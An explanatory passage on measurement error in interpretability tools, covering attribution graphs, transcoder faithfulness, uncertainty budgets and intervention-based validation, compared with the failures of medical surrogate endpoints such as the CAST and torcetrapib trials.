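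## How much error does an attribution graph carry?

A circuit tracer has the same gaps as its dictionary, because a concept without a latent cannot appear as a node in an attribution graph. Unlike a dictionary, the graph also describes which latents influence which others, and each step of building it can add error to that description. Error nodes record some of this error, but the graph does not show the rest.

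### Where error enters

Ameisen and colleagues build a graph in six steps, each with its own source of error:

1. They train a transcoder to imitate the model's MLP blocks. For the 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 latents active on an average token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 latents active.
2. They replace the blocks with the transcoder. Each layer now receives slightly wrong input from the layers before it, so errors build up.
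3. For one prompt, they add back what the transcoder missed and freeze two things at their original values: the attention patterns and the normalisation, a rescaling that keeps activations at a steady size.
4. They calculate how much each active latent influences later ones. Inactive latents get no node.
5. They prune the nodes and links that matter least.
6. They label the remaining latents and group similar ones. Addition problems let them check a latent on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Even there, they had at first mistaken a latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" for one that detects any sum ending in 5.

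The best-known figure is for the error after step 2, when the replacement model chose the same next token as the original in about 50% of cases. This test was demanding because Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original on 98.7% of tokens, but on prompts from the tasks under study. The match rate depends on the prompts as well as the tool and the model, just as a blood test's error depends on the type of sample, so it should be quoted with the prompts used.

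The exact match in step 3 holds only for that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. Ameisen and colleagues compare the patched model to an approximation of a curve near one point. For example, the line tangent to x² at x = 3 is 6x − 9. At x = 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the curve 9.61, but at x = 5 they give 21 and 25. An exact match at the starting point doesn't show how quickly the line and curve diverge.

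### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores summarise how much of a graph rests on error nodes. To calculate them, Ameisen and colleagues first turn each node's inputs into shares. They ignore signs, so inputs of +3 and −1 count as 75% and 25%. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and one node's influence on another is the total strength of all the paths between them. If A is the table of shares, the table of influences is:

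B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A covers paths with one link, A² paths with two, and so on. I is the identity matrix.

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's inputs that comes from tokens or latents, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output, so a node with some input from error nodes still counts in part.

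Suppose a graph is a single chain from a token through latents A and B to the output, with an error node feeding each step:

| Node | Input from the chain | Input from error nodes | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 80% | 20% | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 |
| Latent B | 75% | 25% | 0.9 |
| Output | 90% | 10% | 1 |

The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.54. The completeness score is (0.675 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.9) / 2.575, or about 0.82. The same graph looks about half explained by the replacement score and mostly explained by the completeness score.

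The gap is similar in a real example. The 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", and the graph for this prompt has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. These scores are for this one graph and are not averages over the 260 test prompts. A graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer scores 0.78 on completeness and 0.37 on replacement.

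Those scores are for graphs before pruning. Ameisen and colleagues then count pruned nodes as error, which lowers the score. They show the effect on one acronym prompt:

| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, a researcher reads 55 nodes and leaves 30% of the weighted input unexplained. Cutting the unexplained share to 13% would mean reading more than four times as many nodes. Pruning error is at least easy to measure. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) builds similar graphs for image generators, where the contributions to a latent add up exactly before any links are pruned. Its default pruning raised the average relative error by about 4 percentage points.

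Scores have improved on small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reaches a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Its transcoders still explain only 70–80% of the variance in the activations, so a high graph score does not imply an accurate reconstruction.

A low score is a useful warning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from, and almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. A high score is harder to interpret, because both scores measure how much of the graph comes from latents, not whether the latents play the roles the graph gives them. So a completeness of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the explanation is correct.

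### Checking the links against the original model

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each latent in the graph from the original model, one at a time, measured how much the later latents changed, and compared the changes with the influences in the graph. The average rank correlation was 0.72.

A rank correlation compares only the order of two lists. Suppose a graph predicts effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the measured effects are 1, 10, 5 and 100. Only the middle two are in a different order, so the rank correlation is 0.8, although the last effect is 25 times the prediction. This test therefore supports using a graph to decide which latents to examine first. Like the correlations laboratories relied on in the early 1970s, it can miss a large bias. The test also ignored whether an effect was positive or negative.

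In a second test, the researchers applied the same perturbation to the patched model and the original, then compared the size and direction of the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because two changes of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared difference of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The error is therefore about 63% (√0.4) as long as the change itself.

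The errors compounded over more layers. The direction of the change drifted gradually, but its size could become very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is responsible. Their graphs are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size, and are more reliable across a few layers than across many.

Their experiments on individual explanations have similar limits. If a graph shows latent A exciting B, which excites C, then suppressing A will lower B almost by construction, because B's input is a fixed sum that includes A. Only the effects on C and the output test the graph. The researchers also usually had to do more than remove a latent, so they set latents to the negative of their normal values. For one group of latents that promotes the letter A in the acronym prompt, even that had only a minor effect on the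 output, though suppressing the group five times as strongly did change it. They also tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. A laboratory that reported the highest of several readings would overstate the amount, and these experiments are likewise a poor guide to the size of an effect in normal operation.

### Errors that leave no trace in the graph

Some errors bias every graph in the same direction, and neither more prompts nor a higher completeness score would expose them. Frozen attention is the clearest case. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The graph shows that the model did so because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that it looked back for the word that had followed "Aunt".

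The omission is more serious for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a latent that is active on the correct option, but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The researchers say this problem made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. No error node marks the gap, because the transcoder reconstructed its part of the computation well. The disturbance tests cannot reveal it either, because the researchers also froze attention in the original model during those tests.

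Attribution graphs also omit inactive latents. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that promote "can't answer", and recognising a known name switches them off. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, these latents are missing from the graph, although their inactivity is part of the reason it answers. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This method works when a researcher already suspects what the missing latent does.

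A transcoder can also show a mechanism that the network doesn't have. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) studies a tiny network that turns each number in a list into its absolute value. The network handles each number separately, with one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. Olah trained a transcoder on the network's inputs and outputs, but made 5% of the inputs the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a latent for that exact list, which reduced the sparsity penalty because a faithful solution needs three latents. This makes the network look as if it had memorized the list, which it hasn't.

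Olah asks readers to treat the result as preliminary and offers a partial defence of transcoders. Each transcoder has to reproduce the model's real state after every layer, which limits how far its method can differ from the model's. Similarly, two sorting programs that must have identical memory after every step are probably the same program. Olah found that, in this example, the false latent disappeared when training also matched how the output responds to small changes in the input.

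### A transcoder that skips a step

Cross-layer transcoders weaken that defence, because a latent in an early layer can write directly to all later ones. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, researchers examined the problem in a network that they had built by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

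e = ReLU(a − b − 1)  f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)  h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If a is true and b is false, e is 1 − (−1) − 1, or 1. If they are equal, e and f are both 0. The first layer therefore works out the two XORs, and the second layer combines them with one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

When both XORs are true, the sum is 2 and i is 1. When one or neither is true, i is 0.

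The researchers then trained transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. One with a separate dictionary for each layer found both steps. A cross-layer transcoder also reconstructed everything perfectly, but with enough pressure for sparsity it used no latents in the second layer. Its eight working latents formed a lookup table in the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the XOR results and the final answer.

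When a and c are true and b and d are false, e and g are 1 in the real network, so i is 1. If we block e, the sum falls to 1 and i becomes 0. The transcoder's graph has no link from e to i, so it predicts that i stays at 1.

The usual validation experiment would miss this error. Suppressing the latent for that input removes e and g from the real network, and i falls to 0, as the graph predicts. But the graph has the mechanism wrong, and only an experiment that interferes with the step between the layers would show that.

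Training favours the shortcut because of the sparsity penalty, which Ameisen and colleagues base on the combined length of everything a latent writes. One latent that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4, or 2, while four separate latents, one per layer, have lengths that add up to 4. The same reduction in penalty favoured the "blue square" latent over separate latents for colour and shape.

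A transcoder that skips a real step may also get a higher replacement score than one that includes it. If 80% of each node's input comes from the chain, a chain of three links has a score of 0.8³, or 0.51, and a chain of two links has a score of 0.64. For one analogy about capital cities, the average path in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs was 2.3 links long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. Some of that shortening is a fair simplification, since a model may repeat the same information in several layers, but the score does not distinguish this from a missing step.

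#### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

In real models nobody knows the true steps, so the evidence is indirect. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 latents per layer. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later ones. The separate transcoders had similar numbers of active latents in every layer, so the imbalance probably comes from the cross-layer method rather than from GPT-2.

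In graphs for Gemma 2 2B on memorised texts, invented prompts and ordinary sentences, every layer contributed a similar amount to the output when the graphs used separate transcoders. When they used the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers.

The two kinds of graph can also support different explanations of the same prediction. In the MIT License, a widely used software licence, Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The separate transcoders had latents that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. These were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in a licence the researchers made up. The cross-layer graph contained no equivalent latents and suggested that the model simply recalls a memorised text. A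 safety team predicting how the model handles an unfamiliar licence would draw opposite conclusions from the two graphs.

#### Objections and replies

Critics asked whether the toy result matters, since a single layer could compute the same function and the lookup table gets every answer right. The researchers replied that the network does use two steps, and that people train transcoders to learn how a model reaches its answers. Another critic cared about faithfulness only if unfaithful circuits make wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing inputs other than +1 and −1. The researchers welcomed the test but consider faithfulness a stricter requirement than correct predictions. If one program multiplies by repeated addition and another by long multiplication, both can be correct for every pair of numbers, so their outputs wouldn't show which method each one used.

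The critic's standard seems more useful for judging fitness for purpose because it ties the error to something a user might do. The toy transcoder still fails that standard if interventions count, because it wrongly predicts what happens when we block e.

The evidence from real models is easier to dispute, and the researchers accept that it is only suggestive. The licence example might reflect one missing latent and not a general bias. Gemma may also look up the licence, in which case the extra steps would be artefacts of the separate transcoders, though the effect of suppressing the verb latents makes this less likely. A lookup table works for 16 inputs but may be impractical for a language model. The researchers proposed penalising what a latent writes to each layer separately, but somebody who tried this on Alibaba's Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how the active latents were spread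 across layers.

In Ameisen and colleagues' own disturbance tests, separate and cross-layer transcoders showed broadly similar directional agreement with the original model. The separate ones had the smaller error one layer after a disturbance, and the cross-layer ones accumulated error slightly more slowly. Neither kind is a safe reference for the other, but a claim that appears in only one kind of graph needs an extra test.

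### Combining the errors

Metrologists have a standard method for combining several errors into one figure. It comes from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, usually called the GUM, which JCGM also maintains. If a result y depends on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the combined uncertainty u(y) is:

u(y)² = Σ cᵢ² u(xᵢ)² + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ r(xᵢ, xⱼ) u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ)

Each u(xᵢ) is the standard uncertainty of one input, expressed as a standard deviation. Each sensitivity cᵢ is how much y changes when that input changes by one unit. The second sum covers every pair of inputs, and r is the correlation between their errors, from −1 to 1. If all the correlations are zero, the second sum is zero and the squares add up, as they did for the three links in the cholesterol test's chain of comparisons.

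The formula requires the result to be a known function of the inputs, and nearly linear over the range of the errors. The analyst must also have corrected any known bias, included the uncertainty of that correction, and know the correlations among the inputs. Doubling u(y) to get a range that covers about 95% of cases also requires the result to roughly follow a bell curve.

Suppose a graph supports the claim that latent A raises the score of an output token by way of latents B and C. In the graph, one unit of A adds 2 units to B, one unit of B adds 0.5 to C, and one unit of C adds 3 to the token's score. Removing one unit of A should therefore lower the score by 2 × 0.5 × 3, or 3, along this path. A budget for the claim might look like this, with invented sizes:

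| Source of error | Size | How researchers could estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Link from A to B | 10% | Change A by several amounts in the original model and measure B |
| Link from B to C | 20% | Change B and measure C |
| Link from C to the output | 20% | Change C and measure the score |
| Pruned paths | 0.3 missing from A's total effect | Add up A's influence along the paths they removed |
| Frozen attention | unknown | Repeat the experiment with attention free to change |
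| Skipped steps, inactive latents | unknown | Use another kind of transcoder and contrasting prompts |

The pruned paths are a known bias, so the researchers can correct for it and predict a total effect of 3.3. The first three rows go into the formula. For a product, the percentages take the place of the separate uncertainties, and the result depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between the link errors | Combined uncertainty | Effect along the path |
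|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3 ± 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 3 ± 1.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 3 ± 1.5 |

The first row assumes that the three errors are unrelated. The last row adds the percentages, 10 + 20 + 20, which assumes that the errors always move together. Neither assumption is likely to hold, since one transcoder produced all three links and an error in an early layer feeds into later ones. Doubling the uncertainty in the last row gives a range from 0 to 6, so under that assumption the graph could not establish that A has any effect along this path.

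The unknown rows are a bigger problem. Leaving them out of the formula treats them as zero, but a frozen attention pattern could account for half of the effect. If a graph omits a step, the product of its links also describes the wrong calculation, and the uncertainties of the individual links don't include that error.

The published scores can't be added to get a graph's total error. A completeness of 0.70, a rank correlation of 0.72 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 don't amount to errors of 30%, 28% and 20%, because they measure different things (a share of input, agreement in order, and agreement in direction) and their shortfalls have no common unit. The scores also overlap. The transcoder's reconstruction error affects all three, so adding them would count it several times.

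The claim that A acts through B and C is also partly a yes-or-no claim, so a plus-or-minus figure is the wrong way to express its uncertainty. If each of the three links has an 85% chance of being real, the chance that all three are real is 61% if mistakes are independent. It could be anywhere from 55% to 85%, depending on how often the mistakes coincide. These figures don't include the variation between prompts and settings that Méloux and colleagues found in circuits, or the effect of retraining the transcoder.

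### Testing on interventions that nobody fitted

Researchers can avoid much of this arithmetic by using the explanation to predict the results of interventions they have not yet tried, then measuring the prediction error. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) develops this idea by treating each intervention as a measurement that gives one equation about the model's parts. If an experimenter changes parts 2 and 5 together, the response is roughly a₂x₂ + a₅x₅, where each a is the amount a part was changed and each x is that part's unknown effect. With several such experiments, researchers can solve for the effects.

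A remainder, w, covers whatever the sum misses. Erramilli proves a limit on its size:

|w| ≤ (L/2) × ε × D² + τ/ε + ν

Here ε is the size of the intervention, L is an upper limit on how sharply the model's response curves, and D² reflects how far a unit intervention moves the activations. τ is the error in the raw difference between the two outputs, and ν is the remaining sampling error. Error from curvature grows with ε, but the raw error is divided by ε, so small interventions magnify it. With (L/2) × D² = 0.01 and τ = 0.25, the first two terms add up to 0.26 at ε = 1, 0.10 at ε = 5 and 0.21 at ε = 20. Researchers who suppress a latent five times as strongly as its normal activity are making this trade-off, even if they don't calculate it.

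The bound is hard to use directly because nobody knows L for a language model. Erramilli recommends fitting a simple explanation on one set of interventions and testing it on another, at the size people intend to use, then fitting a single scale factor if the errors are too large. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, effects estimated from local slopes accounted for 82% of the variation in the responses to new, larger interventions. One scale factor raised this to 96%, and as few as eight extra measurements gave about 95%. Attribution graphs might benefit from the same correction, since they predict the directions of effects better than their sizes, but Erramilli did not test them.

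Sometimes no scale factor can correct the error because the parts interact. GPT-2 Small completes "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to" with "Bob". Earlier research identified a main group of attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) that promote the right name, and a backup group. Erramilli measured how far the score for Bob exceeded the score for Alice. Replacing the main group's output with its average lowered this lead by 0.463, and doing the same to the backup group lowered it by 0.350. Replacing both lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the 0.813 expected if the effects added up.

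The backup heads seem unimportant while the main ones are working. A 30% uncertainty on the sum would give a range of about 0.57 to 1.06, or 0.33 to 1.30 if doubled, and neither range includes the true value. The GUM formula fails here because it assumes the function is known, and the sum is the wrong function.

Erramilli then ran 239 combinations of removals. Adding up the groups' separate effects explained 75% of the variation across combinations not used for fitting, and allowing each pair of groups to interact raised this to 91%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger model, an additive explanation with a scale correction explained 98% of the variation in refusals, and interactions gave no detectable improvement. Researchers can therefore also use the test to decide when to stop adding detail.

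It is important to test an explanation on interventions that weren't used to fit it, because a flexible explanation can fit its own data for the wrong reason. If every experiment that suppressed latent P also suppressed Q, nobody could say which one mattered until an experiment separated them. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026), which applies Erramilli's procedure to text and genomic models, estimates 55 effects from 78 interventions, so a good fit to those 78 would prove little. On interventions not used for fitting, the most detailed version beat the next best in all 100 splits of the data.

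To test an attribution graph this way, researchers would record its predictions first and then intervene on latents, and combinations of latents, that they had not used to build or adjust it. Some of the experiments should leave attention free to change, or the test would miss changes in attention just as the graph does. Others should interfere with steps that the graph lacks, as blocking e did in the Boolean network. A blank is also useful, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes one made of randomly chosen latents, matched to the tested latents in number and distribution across layers. The resulting prediction error includes every source of error, known or unknown, that affects the new experiments. A team can compare it with a limit for the graph's intended use, as a laboratory does with allowable total error.

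A team needs to test the quantity it will act on. In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli (2026) found that explanations with interactions predicted new effects in GPT-2 Small more accurately, but did not reliably lead to better choices of which heads to remove. One reason is that an average can hide differences between prompts. Suppose one change to a model lowers the rate of harmful answers by 8 points on every type of prompt, while another lowers it by 20 points on half and raises it by 2 on the rest. The second has the better average, 9 points, but a team that cares about the worst case should choose the first. When Erramilli trained the predictor directly on the loss that each action causes, that loss fell by 18.5% on GPT-2 Small and by 8.9% on Qwen.

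## Why did accepted stand-in measures fail in medicine?

In *ObserverBench*, predicting effects more accurately did not reliably lead to better decisions. Medical researchers have had a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, measures they use in place of deaths or heart attacks because counting those takes many patients and many years. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a trial of a drug to prevent prostate cancer that could have needed more than 50,000 men if it had counted symptoms or deaths. Counting positive biopsies instead cut that number by a factor of three.

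But in two large trials, the surrogate improved and more patients died.

### Fewer extra heartbeats, more deaths

After a heart attack, some patients have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These patients have almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart problems. Doctors had a plausible explanation for the link, because the extra beats can turn into a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats effectively. The FDA approved them for people with life-threatening or severe rhythm problems, although nobody had tested whether they prevented deaths. According to Fleming and DeMets, more than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States.

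The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in 1987, tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs saved lives. The sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, describes the design. Doctors recorded the heartbeats of heart attack survivors for at least 18 hours and chose people who had six or more extra beats an hour, a weakened heart, and mild symptoms or none. They first tried the drugs on each patient. For the main comparison, they randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo, including only those whose extra beats had fallen by at least 80% and whose short runs of rapid beats had fallen by at least 90%.

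By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had passed this stage, so every patient in the comparison had already responded to a drug. The *Preliminary report* (1989) records 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 on placebo, which led the researchers to stop using both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, the final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on either drug (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were sudden (43 compared with 16), the kind the drugs were supposed to prevent.

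The trial continued with moricizine, but the researchers stopped that part early too, because of excess deaths and cardiac arrests.

Outside a trial, the harm would have been hard to see. Some heart attack survivors die regardless of treatment, so a doctor whose patient died while taking flecainide would probably have blamed the heart disease.

Researchers still disagree about how far the result extends. The *Preliminary report* left open whether it applied to other kinds of patients. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scarring and poor blood supply after heart attacks, and objects that guidelines extended the warning to heart conditions CAST did not study. Philosophers usually cite the case as evidence that statistics are a better guide than reasoning about mechanisms. But *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of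 Sponsorship Bias?* reports Holman's objection that it was a case of massive sponsorship bias, and therefore a poor basis for choosing between statistics and reasoning about mechanisms.

### Better cholesterol, more deaths

HDL and LDL are particles that carry cholesterol in the blood. Coronary heart disease is more common in people with low HDL cholesterol or high LDL cholesterol. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL, so a drug that blocks it should raise HDL cholesterol and lower LDL cholesterol. *Illuminating HDL* (Rader, 2007) traces the idea to people in Japan whose genetic lack of CETP gave them extremely high HDL. Blocking CETP also slowed artery disease in rabbits, according to *Lessons learned from the Investigation of Lipid Level Management* (Barter, 2009).

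Pfizer tested its CETP blocker torcetrapib in a trial named ILLUMINATE, which enrolled 15,067 people with heart disease or diabetes. For the first four to ten weeks, participants took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, if they needed it to bring their LDL below 100 mg/dL. The researchers then randomly assigned 7,533 to torcetrapib plus atorvastatin and 7,534 to atorvastatin plus placebo, and planned to follow them for an average of four and a half years.

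An independent board reviewed the major events every month. On 1 December 2006, it saw that 82 people had died in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the other group, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet (2006). The next day, Pfizer announced that it was ending the drug's development.

*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports that after a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL cholesterol was 72.1% higher and their LDL cholesterol 24.9% lower. The surrogate, cholesterol, had changed as hoped, but patients on torcetrapib had major cardiovascular events at a rate 25% higher than the comparison group and died at a rate 58% higher (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%).

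Over a median of 550 days, 1.2% of the torcetrapib group died, compared with 0.8% of the placebo group. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports 49 cardiovascular deaths on torcetrapib and 35 on placebo, and 40 deaths from other causes on torcetrapib and 20 on placebo. Rader adds that cancer killed 24 people on torcetrapib and 14 on placebo, while infections killed 9 on torcetrapib and none on placebo.

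Nobody has established why torcetrapib caused harm. It also raised blood pressure and aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt balance, and Rader thinks these side effects probably contributed. Patients whose potassium fell more, a sign of excess aldosterone, died more often. But patients whose blood pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg died less often than the rest (0.9% compared with 1.5%), the opposite of what we would expect if higher blood pressure had contributed to the deaths. The trial's investigators could not rule out that blocking CETP is itself harmful. *Relationship between atorvastatin dose and the harm caused by torcetrapib* (2012), a later analysis by Barter, Rye and colleagues, found the harm only in patients on the 10 mg dose of atorvastatin, but a pattern found by dividing patients into subgroups after a trial may be due to chance.

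### How a stand-in can fail

Fleming and DeMets admit that they can only speculate about why a particular surrogate failed, but they describe several ways it can happen.

The surrogate may not be on the causal path. Smokers with stained fingers get more lung cancer, but bleaching the stains would not protect them. Similarly, extra heartbeats might be a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death.

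A surrogate can also be on only one of several causal paths to the outcome. If high cholesterol caused 30% of the deaths in a group of patients, a drug that removed its effect would still leave the other 70%. Anyone who assumed that cholesterol caused all the deaths would greatly overestimate the drug's benefit.

Sometimes a treatment works through a mechanism that doesn't affect the surrogate, so researchers miss a real benefit. In children with an inherited immune disorder, the drug interferon-γ cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on how well their cells killed bacteria in the laboratory. The researchers had originally planned a shorter trial that could measure only the laboratory result, which would have led them to reject an effective drug.

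Fleming and DeMets think the most plausible explanation for these failures is usually that the treatment has other, unexpected effects. In a four-year trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, sodium fluoride raised bone density in the lower spine by 35%. But it also made their bones brittle, and women on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 on placebo. A review of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments found a similar problem. Cholesterol fell by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total deaths by 1%. These figures are consistent if about 70 of every 100 deaths without treatment were coronary. Treatment would then reduce those 70 to about 64 and raise the other 30 to about 37, for a total of about 101.

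A surrogate can mislead even when it is the only causal path to the outcome. Noisy measurements can hide part of a treatment's benefit, and a statistically clear change in the surrogate may be too small or too brief to affect the outcome.

### What Prentice required of a surrogate

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. To make this checkable, he set two conditions:

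λ_T{t; S(t), x} = λ_T{t; S(t)}

λ_T{t; S(t)} ≠ λ_T(t)

Here λ_T is the rate at which patients reach the true outcome, such as death, at time t. S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to that time, and x is the treatment. The equation means that patients with the same surrogate history have the same risk, whichever treatment they received. The inequality means that risk varies with the surrogate history.

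A correlation satisfies only the inequality. Suppose a drug raises a blood marker, and patients with a high marker die less often. In this invented trial, each group has 1,000 patients:

| Marker level | Untreated patients | Deaths | Treated patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 60 (12%) | 200 | 34 (17%) |
| Medium | 300 | 24 (8%) | 300 | 39 (13%) |
| High | 200 | 8 (4%) | 500 | 45 (9%) |
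| Total | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 | 118 |

Untreated patients with a low marker are three times as likely to die as those with a high marker, and the marker also predicts death among treated patients. The drug leaves 300 fewer people in the low group and 300 more in the high group. If the marker captured the drug's whole effect, the death rates at the low, middle and high levels would stay at 12%, 8% and 4%, and 68 treated patients would die. But the drug also adds five percentage points to every treated patient's risk of death, so 118 die. Comparing treated and untreated patients at the same marker level reveals this added risk, because the treated patients die more often at every level.

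A drug can improve a marker and still shorten lives, even if the marker correlates perfectly with survival among both treated and untreated patients. For example, untreated patients might live exactly as many months as their marker reading, and treated patients 20 months less than theirs. A drug that raises every reading by 10 would then shorten every life by 10 months.

Rader noticed something similar in ILLUMINATE. Among the patients who took torcetrapib, those whose HDL rose more had fewer major cardiovascular events, although the torcetrapib group as a whole had more than the control group.

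Prentice's definition applies to particular treatments, just as the FDA's qualification applies to a particular context of use. He expected blood pressure readings might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare blood pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare cholesterol drugs.

Prentice's conditions are difficult to confirm. The equation requires the treatment to have no remaining effect once we account for the surrogate, and a trial that is too small may miss such an effect. Molenberghs (2002) also points out that the two conditions are equivalent to Prentice's definition only for yes-or-no endpoints.

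### Testing a surrogate across trials

Later statisticians turned to comparing many trials. For each trial, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, a, and its effect on the true outcome, b. They then fit a line through the trials:

b = γ₀ + γ₁a + error

Suppose five drugs of one type lower a marker by 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25%, and lower deaths by 4, 9, 16, 19 and 26%. If a is the percentage reduction in the marker and b the percentage reduction in deaths, the best-fitting line is b = −1.4 + 1.08a, which accounts for 99% of the variation between trials. For a sixth drug of the same type that lowers the marker by 12%, the line predicts about 12% fewer deaths. Because each trial randomly assigned its patients, this method tests whether drugs' effects on the marker go with their effects on the outcome, which a correlation across patients does not. The method is expensive because researchers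 must count deaths in enough trials before they can rely on the marker alone. The line also provides little information about drugs that work differently.

HIV researchers had a surrogate that failed a simpler version of this test. The virus destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, and many early trials measured the CD4 count. Fleming and DeMets summarise 16 of them:

| | Treatment delayed AIDS or death | Treatment did not |
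|---|---|---|
| CD4 count significantly better | 7 trials | 6 trials |
| CD4 count not significantly better | 1 trial | 2 trials |

Treatment helped in half of all the trials, and in 7 of the 13 (54%) where the CD4 count improved. Researchers could therefore learn almost nothing from a better CD4 count about whether a treatment helped. In the Concorde trial of 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms, those who started the drug zidovudine immediately kept higher CD4 counts than those who waited, but 95 of them died, compared with 76 of those who waited.

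Blood pressure has a better record, at least for diuretics, drugs that make the body lose salt and water. Observational studies had linked each 1 mm Hg reduction to about 5% fewer cardiovascular deaths and 10% fewer strokes, but this was the same sort of evidence as for extra heartbeats. Trials that counted outcomes justified relying on blood pressure. In one, a treatment programme that started with diuretics cut total deaths by 17% among people with mildly raised blood pressure. A second trial, of low-dose diuretics in older people, confirmed the benefits for survival, heart attacks and strokes.

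Fleming and DeMets accept blood pressure as a reliable surrogate for low-dose diuretics but not automatically for new drugs. Cholesterol illustrates how a surrogate's reliability can depend on the treatment. Total deaths did not fall in the 50 trials of other cholesterol-lowering treatments, but in a later Scandinavian trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%.

Fleming and DeMets would still use surrogates to pick promising drugs for larger trials, since a wrong choice at that stage wastes a study. For the final decision, they want trials to measure the outcome itself, unless the surrogate has already been rigorously validated.

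Measuring the changes in heartbeats and cholesterol more exactly would not have prevented the deaths in CAST or ILLUMINATE, because it would not have shown whether those changes helped patients. Similarly, researchers who rank dictionaries by reconstruction score can calculate the score exactly, but they also need evidence that the changes that improve it make a dictionary more useful.

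## Do the scores used to rank dictionaries show that they work?

Researchers cannot directly observe whether a dictionary has found a model's real features, so they rank dictionaries by proxy metrics, which have the same role as surrogate endpoints. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) assembled the collection of metrics that most of the field uses and applied its eight scores to more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs. It scores dictionaries for real language models, unlike SynthSAEBench, which plants known features.

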